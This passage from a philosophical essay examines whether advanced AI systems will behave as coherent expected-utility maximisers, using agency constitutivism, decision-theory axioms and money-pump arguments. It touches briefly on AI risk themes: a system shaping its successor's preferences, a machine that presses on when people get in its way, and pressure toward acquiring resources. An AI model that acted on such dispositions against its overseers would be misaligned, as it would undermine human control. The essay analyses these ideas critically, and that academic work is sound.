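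So the risk argument faces a dilemma. The law reading would guarantee coherent behaviour, but it either implies that people aren't agents or predicts nothing. The standard reading is much more plausible, but we can't infer that a system will comply with a norm from the fact that it is answerable to it. The threshold reading is a compromise that makes the inference from (1) and (2) to (3) valid. But it shares the drawback of the interpretive route, since we would have to find a system mostly coherent before we could call it an agent. We also couldn't infer that it will stay coherent. If it became incoherent next week, the threshold claim would still be true, and the system would no longer be an agent.

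### Enoch's shmagents

The best-known objection to constitutivism comes from Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*. He imagines a shmagent, a being that is very much like an agent but lacks whatever feature constitutivists say is constitutive of agency. In a speech that Ferrero quotes, the shmagent responds to Korsgaard's theory that agents aim to constitute themselves. "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like," it says, and asks why it should be an agent at all.

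The comparison with chess counts against constitutivists. Someone who moves the pieces with no interest in checkmate can agree that he isn't playing chess and keep moving them, because the rules give nobody a reason to play. If agency is optional in the same way, its standards bind only those who already have some reason to be agents. That reason would have to come from outside those standards, so constitutivists would not have explained where norms get their authority.

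Korsgaard and Ferrero both hold that agency is inescapable in a way that chess is not. For Korsgaard, acting is our plight, because we continually have to act, and declining to do anything is also acting. Ferrero argues that agency has the largest jurisdiction of any enterprise, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up are all exercises of agency. Ferrero also argues that agency is closed under reflection. We can step outside chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but we can't step outside agency to ask whether to be agents, because weighing reasons for doing something is already exercising agency. Even a person considering suicide is looking for good enough reasons, and if she decides on it she will take the means. A shmagent that asks for a reason to be an agent is therefore already an agent.

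Enoch anticipated this reply, suggesting that someone might be unable to escape agency but take part half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero answers that ordinary cases of going through the motions are intentional. A man forced at gunpoint to play chess may care nothing for the game, but he is acting in earnest to stay alive. Enoch later objected that the shmagent does not have to be a real opponent who can contradict himself, because it illustrates a question that arises for us anyway. This seems fair, and Ferrero does not claim to have answered that question. He accepts that an agent can ask, from within agency, whether she has reason to go on being an agent, and that inescapability doesn't guarantee that she has.

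### The exception at 2:00 am on Tuesdays

Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, extends the objection from moral norms to norms of coherence, with means-end coherence as his main practical example. He asks about beings that were never agents, whereas Enoch's critics concentrated on whether an existing agent could stop being one.

One of them follows the instrumental norm except at 2:00 am on Tuesdays. Suppose Maya, our traveller to Lisbon, has a double like this. At 1:59 on a Tuesday morning, the double intends to go to Lisbon, believes she will get there only if she now intends to check in for her flight, and so intends to check in. At 2:00 she still intends to go and believes she must now intend to check in to get there, but she doesn't intend to check in. At 2:01 the intention returns. Maya would have made a mistake if this happened to her, but the double has made none by her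 own norm, because it contains the exception.

Leffler's first worry is modal escapability: there could be beings with nearly all the abilities of agents that are not subject to the constitutive norms of agency. Maya's double is such a being, and she can be as intelligent and reflective as Maya. She also seems to be under the same requirement to check in at 2:00. But if the instrumental norm applies to Maya because it is constitutive of her agency, it can't apply to the double for that reason. Korsgaard's point about our plight doesn't help, because the double's plight would be to live as the kind of being she is.

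The other worry, underdetermination, applies to constitutivists who say that we should be agents because agency is valuable. Michael Bratman, for example, has argued that intentions help us coordinate our actions over time and govern our own lives. But the double seems to get almost all of these benefits, so they hardly favour Maya's norm over the double's. The double's norm would even be better in some cases. Leffler imagines an evil demon that eternally punishes anyone whose norm lacks the exception, and a burglar who will kill your family unless you have an irrational combination of attitudes. Leffler accepts that coherence may have some value, but argues that constitutivists need it to have more value than the alternatives.

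Some of Leffler's other shmagents may be less of a worry for a minimal constitutivist, because they look like agents on a slightly broader view. His Martians have beliefs and desires but no separate intentions, so Dreier, who starts from desires, could easily count them as agents. Leffler then introduces Saturnians, who have no desires either, only single states that both represent a fact and move them to bring it about. A constitutivist could keep widening the definition of agency to include each new species, but Leffler objects that giving a different explanation for every psychology would be ad hoc. He does allow that constitutivists could instead give up the assumption that rational norms bind every sophisticated being, and settle for norms that bind most humans.

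The double matters more for forecasting. If her exception lasts for one minute of a week, she follows the instrumental norm for the other 10,079 minutes, so she is an agent by any sensible threshold. On the standard reading, however, she is not an agent, because a different norm governs her, while a procrastinator who neglects the means to half his ends is one. Yet the double is more likely than the procrastinator to renew a passport in time.

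### Why one should be coherent, and whether a machine will be

Enoch and Leffler, like Raz and Kolodny, mainly ask why anyone should be coherent, whereas the risk argument depends on whether certain machines will be. Advanced machines might always follow the instrumental norm even if Leffler is right that constitutivism can't explain its authority. They might also be very bad at following it, or not be agents at all, even if constitutivists can fully explain why every agent ought to take the means to its ends.

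The inescapability reply can't close this gap, because it applies only to beings that are already agents. An engineer who wonders whether to build an agent can't avoid exercising her own agency, but nothing follows about what she builds. Ferrero himself calls agency "ontologically optional" and accepts that there could be real shmagents, wholly indifferent to its standards. They don't trouble him because they can't take part in an argument. If one uttered the shmagent's speech, he says, it would matter no more than a parrot reciting it. That is a good answer to a philosophical challenge, but it leaves open whether a shmagent could be dangerous, because a machine can affect people without being able to argue about its reasons.

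One of Ferrero's claims does bear on prediction. He thinks that something truly indifferent to the standards of agency would pass for an agent over long stretches only in extraordinary circumstances, since we have no reason to expect such a "shmagent" to behave as we do. If so, a machine that kept behaving like an agent would very probably be one. This may be right about a shmagent that arose by chance, but engineers look for designs that get the results an agent would get, so the resemblance would not be accidental.

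Leffler imagines Mercurians, fickle creatures with no commitment to the instrumental norm. They still take the means to their ends often enough to survive, because their desires happen to direct their attention to the means. The example suggests that to find out how often Mercurians take the means, we should study how their desires work and what survival on Mercury demands. We would learn very little from knowing whether they count as agents. For machines, the corresponding things to study are how they work and the pressures under which people develop them.

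Those pressures need not favour agents over shmagents that behave almost identically. Suppose a company has two designs for an assistant, an agent that follows the instrumental norm and a shmagent that follows it except in some unusual situation. If that situation never comes up in testing, the two may get identical scores, and the company will have no reason to prefer the agent. If the shmagent is cheaper to run, the company may well choose it.

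## From taking the means to maximising expected utility

According to premise (4), a machine that never fails to take the means to its ends will behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Decision theorists know exactly which preferences an agent must have to behave that way, and a means-end coherent agent can easily lack them. A constitutivist who wants to exclude agents without these preferences has to make agency much more demanding.

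### The four axioms

A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 0.8 chance that a parcel arrives on time and a 0.2 chance that it never arrives. We can write *p*A + (1 − *p*)B for the prospect that yields A with probability *p* and B otherwise. "A ≻ B" means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, and "A ≽ B" means that it either strictly prefers A or is indifferent. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out four standard axioms:

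- **Completeness:** for all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences line up in the way that people's heights do.
- **Continuity:** if A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1 − *q*)C. The agent will risk the worst outcome for a high enough chance of the best, but not for too low a chance.
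- **Independence:** if A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C for every C and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to both sides does not change the ranking.

A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four of these axioms, we can assign utilities to outcomes so that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The converse also holds, so an agent that violates even one axiom does not rank those prospects by expected utility.

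The proof derives the utilities from the preferences. Suppose the delivery robot prefers an on-time parcel to a late one and a late one to none. Given the axioms, there is exactly one probability of on-time delivery at which the robot is indifferent between a guaranteed late delivery and a gamble between on-time delivery and no delivery. We can score on-time delivery 10 and no delivery 0. If the probability is 0.7, late delivery then scores 7. Independence lets us replace a late delivery with the equivalent gamble wherever it occurs in a more complicated prospect. Every prospect then reduces to an overall chance of an on-time parcel, and the robot prefers the prospect with the greater chance. Multiplying that chance by 10 gives the prospect's expected utility.

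The theorem gives no reason to think that any particular agent satisfies the axioms. Omohundro's argument about sure losses is meant to provide one. Premise (4) would not need that argument if means-end coherence implied the axioms, but it does not. Means-end coherence concerns only the necessary means to ends an agent has adopted, whereas the axioms apply to preferences between all prospects, including gambles the agent will never face and outcomes it has never considered pursuing.

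Suppose the robot prefers an on-time parcel to a late one, but will not accept any risk of injuring a pedestrian, however small, to avoid being late. This violates continuity, which requires that some chance of on-time delivery short of certainty be high enough for the robot to accept the remaining risk of injury. The robot can still take every necessary means to the deliveries it intends to make, and most of its neighbours would prefer that it refuse the risk.

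### A gap between two jobs

Nadia has job offers from a school (A) and an orchestra (B). She prefers the school job with a £1,000 bonus (A⁺) to the same job without it, so A⁺ ≻ A. But the two careers are good in such different ways that she neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good, whether or not the school job comes with the bonus.

She isn't indifferent between the school job and the orchestra, because adding the bonus to the school job doesn't settle the matter for her. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would strictly prefer any improved version of A to B. From A⁺ ≻ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A⁺ ≽ B. It also excludes B ≽ A⁺, which together with A ≽ B would imply A ≽ A⁺. Her preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them, because it would have to assign the orchestra a number higher than, lower than or equal to the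 school's.

Nadia eventually picks the orchestra. She believes she will get the job only if she decides today to sign the contract, so she decides to sign it. She gives notice at her old job, finds a flat, and turns down the school because she knows she can't do both. She would have been just as thorough if she had picked the school. She fully satisfies means-end coherence and consistency of intentions, but she violates completeness.

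A defender of premise (4) may reply that only behaviour matters. Bales interprets preferences as dispositions to choose, and Nadia does choose when she has to. Suppose, then, that she weakly prefers one option to another whenever she would be willing to choose it over the other. She would be willing to take either job, with or without the bonus, so A ≽ B and B ≽ A⁺. Transitivity then requires A ≽ A⁺, but she would never turn down the bonus when choosing between the two versions of the school job. Under the new definition, her preferences are therefore complete but not transitive. Nadia could make them transitive by adopting a rule of always choosing the orchestra, but neither of the two requirements on her intentions obliges her to adopt such a rule.

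### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to independence in 1953. Imagine that Tom will draw one of 100 lottery tickets at random. He first chooses between the top two rows of this table, and then, in a separate lottery, between the bottom two.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain £1m | £1m | £1m | £1m |
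| Mixed gamble | nothing | £5m | £1m |
| 0.11 chance of £1m | £1m | £1m | nothing |
| 0.10 chance of £5m | nothing | £5m | nothing |

Like many people, Tom takes the certain £1m over the mixed gamble, which has a 0.89 chance of £1m, a 0.10 chance of £5m and a 0.01 chance of nothing. In the second lottery he takes the 0.10 chance of £5m. Let *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₅ be his utilities for nothing, £1m and £5m. If he maximises expected utility, his first choice implies that

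*u*₁ > 0.89*u*₁ + 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀

and subtracting 0.89*u*₁ from both sides gives

0.11*u*₁ > 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀.

His second choice implies that

0.10*u*₅ + 0.90*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁ + 0.89*u*₀

and subtracting 0.89*u*₀ from both sides gives

0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁.

These results contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. The table shows how Tom has broken independence. In each lottery, his two options differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and they differ in the same way both times. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever option he takes, so they should not affect his choice.

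Tom has not neglected any means that he believes necessary. If his end is to become a millionaire, he doesn't believe he must take the certain £1m, since the mixed gamble would very probably make him a millionaire too. In the second lottery either option might make him a millionaire, so neither is necessary. He would be incoherent if he intended to win £5m, because in the first lottery he turned down the only means to it. But he can prefer £5m to £1m without intending to win £5m, and someone who takes the certain £1m presumably doesn't intend to. If his end were to maximise expected utility, means-end coherence would require him to choose the options that do so, but he would then be a maximiser because of the end he has rather than because he takes the means to it.

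One way to defend the axioms is to describe the outcomes more finely. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, discusses a simpler experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Almost all their subjects preferred a certain $400 to a one-half chance of $1,000, but preferred a one-tenth chance of $1,000 to a one-fifth chance of $400. This also contradicts expected-utility theory if only the money matters. Tversky suggested that a subject who gambles and loses in the first choice gets nothing and also misses out on a certain $400. If we count that as worse than just getting nothing, the contradiction disappears, and Tom's choices can be reconciled with the axioms in the same way. Tom may in fact care about missing out. But means-end coherence doesn't require him to, and if he cares only about the money, he is still an agent who breaks the axiom.

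### Davidson on transitivity

A constitutivist could respond to Nadia and Tom by adding conditions for agency. Buchak writes in *Decision Theory* that philosophers' interest in the theory brings together two lines of thought, one about how people ought to act and the other about what action consists in. The constitutivist can reach premise (4) only if the axioms belong to the second.

Davidson gave an influential argument that transitivity is a condition of agency. He compared preference with length and weight. If someone reported that one rod was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would assume he had measured badly. We could hardly make sense of assigning numbers to lengths if "longer than" were not transitive. Davidson thought the case of preference was similar, though less extreme. If a man seems to prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*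 and *c* to *a* at a single time, it is hard to say what would convince us that he really has all three preferences, because we can attribute preferences only against a background of coherent attitudes.

Davidson had tested such theories himself. He and Merrill Carlsmith asked people to choose between every pair in a small set of options, and repeated this over several sessions. The subjects received nothing until the end, so they could not learn from the results. At first some chose in circles, but the circles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent. Davidson also combined each person's choices from all the sessions, and assumed that the person really preferred whichever option in a pair they had picked more often. On that assumption, there were almost no circles even at the start. He took this to show how readily we interpret people as consistent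 and dismiss an occasional inconsistent choice as a mistake.

Transitivity is therefore a plausible but modest addition to minimal constitutivism, at least for agents that have preferences. Davidson required only "a large degree of rationality and consistency", which leaves room for some genuinely circular preferences. He also avoided calling decision theory necessarily true, saying instead that he doubted we have a clear idea of what would show it to be false. And his argument applies only to preferences at one time. He pointed out that a theory of this kind has no predictive power unless we assume that beliefs and values stay the same, and he found that merely asking his subjects to choose changed their later choices. An agent could have transitive preferences on Monday and different ones on Tuesday, whereas a coherent optimiser has to keep its goals.

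Transitivity also leaves the two counterexamples alone. Nadia's preference for the bonus is not part of a circle, and neither are Tom's choices.

### Completeness and independence

Davidson listed completeness among the requirements of a rational pattern of preferences. But Nadia, whose preferences are incomplete, is much easier to understand than the man who prefers in a circle. We can say exactly what her attitudes are, and we know what evidence would convince us of them: she hesitates for weeks, and £1,000 makes no difference. Completeness is a condition for measuring her preferences on a single scale, as we measure length, where any two rods are either equal or unequal. She would still have preferences if they did not fit on one scale, though our description of them would be less tidy. We could use several utility functions and say that she prefers an option only when all of them rank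 it higher.

The evidence might be less clear in other cases. Davidson found that his subjects vacillated between some pairs of options, and wondered whether they could not tell which they preferred or kept changing their minds. An interpreter who assumed completeness would have to choose an explanation of this kind. But we can recognise people who vacillate as agents without first deciding how to describe their vacillation.

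There is a better Davidsonian argument for independence, or something like it. A woman who turns down a bet may think she is unlikely to win or may not care much for the prize, so we can't infer either her beliefs or her values from her choices without knowing the other. Davidson admired the solution that Frank Ramsey found in 1926. Suppose we offer her $1,000 if it rains and a kick if it doesn't, or the reverse. If she is indifferent between the two bets, she must think rain exactly as likely as not. We can then use bets on rain to measure how much she values other things, and use those values to measure her other beliefs. The method works only if she would be indifferent whichever two prizes we attached to rain, so a strong theory about her choices must already be true. Someone might conclude that a being whose choices did not fit expected-utility theory would have no definite beliefs and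 desires.

That would go too far, because Tom's choices make equally good sense under Lara Buchak's theory, which allows people to give extra weight to worse possibilities. Suppose Tom values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Let his utilities be 0 for nothing, 1 for £1m and 2 for £5m. The certain £1m is worth 1, while the mixed gamble is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, so he takes the certain £1m. In the second lottery, the chance of £1m is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the chance of £5m is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, so he goes for £5m. He has definite beliefs, definite values and a cautious attitude to risk. Ramsey's first step would also work on him, since if he thought rain as likely as not, he would not mind which of two prizes he got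 if it rained and which he got if it didn't.

Perhaps an interpreter needs to find some systematic connection between an agent's choices and the probabilities. But independence is only one such connection, and Tom's is no harder to understand.

### A theory of rationality without maximising

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum rejects the standard by which Nadia and Tom might still look a little irrational, and by which a very capable machine would presumably do better. *Precis of rational powers in action* (Tenenbaum 2023) summarises his book *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), which replaces the orthodox theory with one that uses almost the same elements as minimal constitutivism. One principle connects pursuing an end with pursuing sufficient means to it, and another prohibits pursuing incompatible ends. Neither starts from preferences. Both apply to actions that take time, such as writing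 a book. The ends of such actions are usually indeterminate, because the author has not settled in advance how good the book must be or exactly when it must be finished.

Tenenbaum describes a commuter who daydreams on the train until he reaches his stop. At any moment he could have marked an essay, read a novel or moved to a slightly better seat. If rationality means choosing the option with the highest expected utility, he fell short whenever one of these would have been better than daydreaming. Decision theorists can excuse him because people have limited attention. Tenenbaum thinks the commuter needs no excuse, since he was going to work and took perfectly good means of getting there.

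The same approach allows an agent to settle for enough. Suppose a woman who is baking a cake stops to listen to the radio. At every moment she would prefer to listen for one more millisecond, which will make no difference to the cake, but if she always acts on that preference there will be no cake. Tenenbaum argues that no exact moment is best for going back to the kitchen. Rationality permits her to act against her preference at many different moments, and requires only that she do so at some of them. She could therefore be irrational over the afternoon as a whole even though she was rational at each moment. Her mistake would not violate means-end coherence, which applies at a single moment, because there may never be a moment when she believes that the cake depends on her deciding to get up right then.

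Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer makes the conflict with decision theory clearer. A scientist attaches a device to a woman's body and pays her $100,000 each time she permanently turns up its electric current by one setting. She can barely feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so she always prefers to go one higher. But at the highest settings she is in agony and would give back all the money to return to zero. Her preferences therefore form a circle. This is awkward for Davidson, because we can make sense of her without transitive preferences, by knowing that her ends are money and a life without much pain.

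According to decision theory, there must be a last setting at which the woman may stop. Tenenbaum finds this implausible. Suppose a man with a bad back is already in exactly as much pain as that last setting causes, and someone offers him $100,000 for an imperceptible increase. It would hardly be irrational for him to accept. A decision theorist can reply that the increases must matter a little even if nobody notices them, because otherwise they could not add up to agony. This reply has some force as an account of what the woman ought to prefer. But she would be an agent even if her preferences were irrational, so the reply does not help to show that transitivity is a condition of agency.

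Some critics of Tenenbaum's theory do not want to return to maximising. Brunero, in *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, argues that the theory is too narrow, because a person can be irrational about an intention before she has begun to act on it. For example, a woman who intends to run a marathon next year and knows she must register today would be irrational if she failed to register, even though she has not yet started training. Adding a requirement on intentions would cover her case without bringing in any of the four axioms.

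Tenenbaum leaves some room for maximising. Some ends have an order of their own, as when one house is a better house than another. Wealth has a particularly simple order, in which more is better if nothing else is at stake, and he thinks decision theory is most convincing there. This gives the risk argument a little support, since that argument is largely about resources. But people want wealth as a general means to their other ends, and they can have enough of it when those ends are going well.

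### What a constitutivist can add

A constitutivist could in principle strengthen the two requirements of the minimal view without specifying which ends an agent must have. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value*, Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes agreed with Kant that some conditions of rational valuing are purely formal, but did not claim to derive any particular values from them.

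Transitivity fits this approach reasonably well if we allow for lapses and for agents like the self-torturer, but completeness fits it much less well. Tenenbaum thinks that a theory of instrumental rationality should not tell people what to care about. He argues that if it lets someone prefer the destruction of a university to scratching his finger, it should also let people pursue ends that don't determine a full ranking. Someone can care about novels and about her job without a view on whether reading 3,182 novels and barely doing her job is better than reading one fewer and doing her job slightly better. If completeness were constitutive of agency, caring about them in this way would make her less than fully an agent. Continuity and independence would similarly exclude some attitudes to risk, including the robot's refusal to endanger pedestrians.

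Even transitivity may be hard to combine with neutrality about ends. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović examines attempts to protect it from counterexamples by describing outcomes more finely, and discusses John Broome's warning that this can make the requirement vacuous. If an orange offered instead of an apple is a different outcome from an orange offered instead of a pear, someone can choose in circles without violating transitivity. We could forbid such fine distinctions on the ground that the difference isn't worth caring about, but then we would be judging people's ends. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that decision theory assumes outcomes are already described in terms of what is relevant to the agent. That preserves neutrality, but then we can't use the axioms to predict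 anything about what a machine will do until we know which differences matter to it.

A constitutivist might look instead to what Tenenbaum calls instrumental virtues. He imagines two cowards who set out to find the Holy Grail and hear that a killer rabbit guards the path. One keeps the end but never dares to go on, so he fails to take the means. The other stays coherent by dropping the end. Tenenbaum thinks that she too falls short of ideal rationality, because cowardice limits her ability to pursue whatever ends she might have. A machine with the opposite virtue, courage, would not give up when people got in its way. That is closer to what the risk argument needs than a complete ranking of jobs, but courage can't be a condition of agency, because cowards are agents too.

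Minimal constitutivists can therefore require little more of agents than roughly transitive preferences at any one time. If they made all four axioms constitutive of agency, premise (4) would be trivially true, but Nadia and Tom would no longer count as agents unless we treated their violations as lapses. We would also have to test a machine's choices against the axioms before calling it an agent. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on language models in *Sparks of Rationality*.

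## Whether the threat of exploitation closes the gap

Nadia and Tom take the means to their ends but do not maximise expected utility. Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, defend premise (4) with an argument that does not depend on what agency is. They argue that an agent that violates the axioms is exploitable, and that a sufficiently advanced system would not remain exploitable. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky compares the many theorems in this area to spotlights shining on the same mathematical structure, expected utility.

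### Three trades and three pennies

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that ends in a sure loss. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives an example in which a trading program prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay a penny each time to swap for the fruit it prefers. The program starts with an apple and £1.

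1. It pays a penny to exchange the apple for a quince.
2. It pays a penny to exchange the quince for a pear.
3. It pays a penny to exchange the pear for an apple.

In every trade, the program preferred what it got to what it gave up, but it now has the same apple and only 97p. After 33 rounds it will have 1p. If it would rather have any fruit than none, and money buys fruit, it has also lost the fruit it could have bought, and gained nothing in return. These preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function fits them.

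The general argument needs much more than this one example. Bales divides it into three premises:

- **Exploitability:** for each of the four axioms, a money pump works against agents that violate it.
- **Avoidance:** advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- **Informativeness:** knowing that advanced AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

Exploitability and avoidance together imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and so behave like a maximiser. Informativeness matters because premise (4) could not support the risk argument if it were compatible with any behaviour. Bales rejects all three premises, although he thinks a weaker claim holds in each case.

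### Continuity and completeness

Bales finds no money pump for continuity in the existing literature. The closest argument is what he calls a quasi-exploitability argument, which we can apply to the delivery robot that would rather be late than accept any risk of injuring a pedestrian. Suppose the robot can pay a penny toll to deliver on time with no risk, and prefers this to being late. It prefers being late to every gamble that includes a risk of injury, so if its preferences are transitive, it must also prefer paying the toll to every such gamble. It will therefore pay a penny to remove a risk of injury, whether that risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a billion.

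The robot does not suffer a sure loss, because it gets a little safety for its penny, though it may seem foolish to pay the same price for a smaller and smaller benefit. Bales doubts that advanced AI would have to avoid such preferences. A system designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and give up some fixed amount of value to avoid any chance of it. A swindler would not find it easy to rob such a system. If he promised it infinite value for £100, it would have to consider whether paying a probable liar was the best way to pursue infinite value, and there would probably be better ways.

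*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe systems need incomplete preferences and utilities that violate continuity, with some goods outweighing any amount of others. Decision theorists already have formal models of agents whose preferences lack continuity, and of agents whose preferences lack both continuity and completeness. Bales worries that these models rule out so little behaviour that they may not tell us much about AI.

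The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenges the money pump for completeness. Suppose the school has offered Nadia a job with the £1,000 bonus. She can exchange this offer for the orchestra job, and later exchange that for the school job without the bonus. She has no preference between the orchestra job and either version of the school job, so she might make both exchanges. She would then be £1,000 worse off than if she had kept the original offer, and no better off in any other way.

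But her preferences do not require her to make either exchange, whereas the fruit trader prefers to make every trade. Thornley points out that she can protect herself with a policy of refusing any option if she has already turned down one that she strictly prefers to it. Once she has given up the school job with the bonus, she will refuse the school job without it and stay with the orchestra. This does not go against her preferences, since she never preferred the school to the orchestra.

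Thornley argues that the policy will never require an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it foresees the choices ahead and how it will make them. Suppose the policy did require this. The agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the policy rules out Y because the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, it also prefers X to Z. It therefore prefers X to both remaining options, and would not have turned X down if it had foreseen this. If the agent could not foresee its choices, its loss may be due to ignorance rather than a defect in its preferences.

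Thornley also argues that none of the "coherence theorems" people cite proves the common claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk such losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects its axioms with expected utility but has nothing to do with losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects maximising expected utility with avoiding strategies that do worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

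If completeness fails, the case for the other axioms is weaker too. Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book on money pumps, assumes completeness in his arguments for the other three. The fruit trades still count against strict preferences that go in a circle, but they do not establish transitivity for weak preferences, which expected-utility theory also requires.

One commenter in *there are no coherence theorems*, a discussion of Thornley's post, objects that the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence, and that completeness seems quite reasonable. Another reply offers a small theorem about an agent that has a price for moving between any two states of the world. If no series of moves that returns the agent to its starting state costs it money overall, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley answers that this rules out only circular preferences. The theorem also assumes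 completeness, as its proponent acknowledges, because an agent with a price for every move has already compared every pair of states.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purposes. Thornley asks whether AI systems will actually decide by maximising expected utility, while Bales wants a model that fits their behaviour. Thornley's policy gives Bales's suspicion some support. Once Nadia has chosen the orchestra over the school job with a bonus, she will refuse the school job without the bonus, as she would if she had preferred the orchestra all along. But we could not have known beforehand which job she would choose, so the model fits her choices only after she has made them and is not much use for forecasting.

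Minimal constitutivism does not supply the missing money pumps, and it may even make completeness less necessary. If Nadia intends to follow Thornley's policy, and knows that taking the school job without the bonus would break it, she would violate consistency of intentions by also intending to take that job. An agent that can form plans and keep to them has a way to avoid losses without ranking all its options. Even the fruit trader could protect itself this way while its preferences remained circular. If it intends to finish the day with its £1, and believes it will do so only if it intends to refuse the trades, means-end coherence requires it to intend to refuse them or give up the end.

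### The costs and benefits of immunity

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, advanced AI might still violate some of them. The argument that it will avoid being exploitable relies on how much work goes into making AI systems capable. Engineers improve them, companies keep the best designs, and AI systems can help train their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should make systems less exploitable.

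Bales replies that some very successful institutions are exploitable. For example, three directors might vote on plans X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director's ranking is transitive, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies still decide by majority vote in highly competitive markets. Greater intelligence may not make agents more coherent either. People violate the axioms in various ways, while many other animals come close to satisfying them, perhaps because creatures that draw finer distinctions have more preferences to keep consistent.

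Bales offers these points only as suggestive, and a board of directors is not much like a program that engineers can retrain. His comparison of benefits and drawbacks is more persuasive. Circular preferences do a system little harm unless somebody knows about them, wants to exploit them and can offer the right trades. Exploiting a system that trades in a rare mineral, for example, requires access to the mineral. And a system that satisfies every axiom is still vulnerable to fraud, threats and people who know more than it does about the stock market.

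Making a system immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. Engineers who spend time removing violations of the axioms can't spend that time teaching the system about finance, which might protect it better. Calculating expected utilities for every detailed state of the world is computationally intractable, and some researchers argue that behaving as if one had calculated them is intractable too. A system can avoid this problem by using a coarse description of the world or by approximating, but it then loses detail or accuracy.

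A further problem arises when an AI system with circular preferences designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to remove or reverse at least one of these, so it might build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would then pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would consider a change for the worse. The original system therefore has a reason to keep the preferences circular, although Omohundro expected that systems able to redesign themselves would remove their own weaknesses.

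Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He still expects some pressure on systems to behave like maximisers, especially in situations they are likely to face and in which exploitation is a serious risk. Those situations might include most of a system's dealings with people.

Grace (2021) makes a claim of about this strength in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that losses from incoherence create an incentive to become coherent. The system may reform its own preferences, its makers may select for coherence, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. She also expects reform to make a system more effective at reaching its goals. For example, two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel will not get as far in any direction as either would alone.

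But an incentive may have very little effect. According to AI Impacts, a system that reforms itself has to detect the incoherence, face a realistic loss large enough to bother about, and be able to change its preferences. The loss also has to motivate it to become coherent. The fruit trader might instead infer that losing three pence was good, because it consisted of three good trades. Grace accepts that nobody knows how strong the force is. She notes that people still make incoherent choices in cases like Tom's, so hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to eliminate them.

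AI systems might also develop complete preferences without any threat of exploitation. When developers collect data to align AI systems with human values, they generally ask people which of two alternatives they prefer and don't let them answer that the two are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers this a basic flaw in current practice. If a system learns complete preferences from such data, the reason may be merely that people weren't allowed to give that answer.

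Minimal constitutivism gives some support to the first of Grace's three mechanisms. If a system intends to stop losing money, and believes it will succeed only if it intends to reform its preferences, it will by and large either intend the reform or give up the end. But it will rarely have to believe this, because it can also refuse the next trade, avoid a particular trader or adopt a policy like Thornley's. Taking means to ends can also work against reform, as with the system that keeps its circular preferences because a reformed successor would waste resources. Makers and competitors can exert pressure on a machine whether or not it is an agent.

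### The twitching robot

If advanced AI did behave like an expected-utility maximiser, we might still learn nothing about what it would do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, imagines a robot that only twitches. Suppose its motors follow a long list of random numbers. We can define a utility function over pairs of a history *h* (everything that has happened so far) and an action *a*:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot does *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

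Over 100 steps the robot scores 100, and any other sequence of movements would score at most 99, so the robot maximises this function. We can construct such a function for any behaviour, including that of a system that always chooses the option labelled "A".

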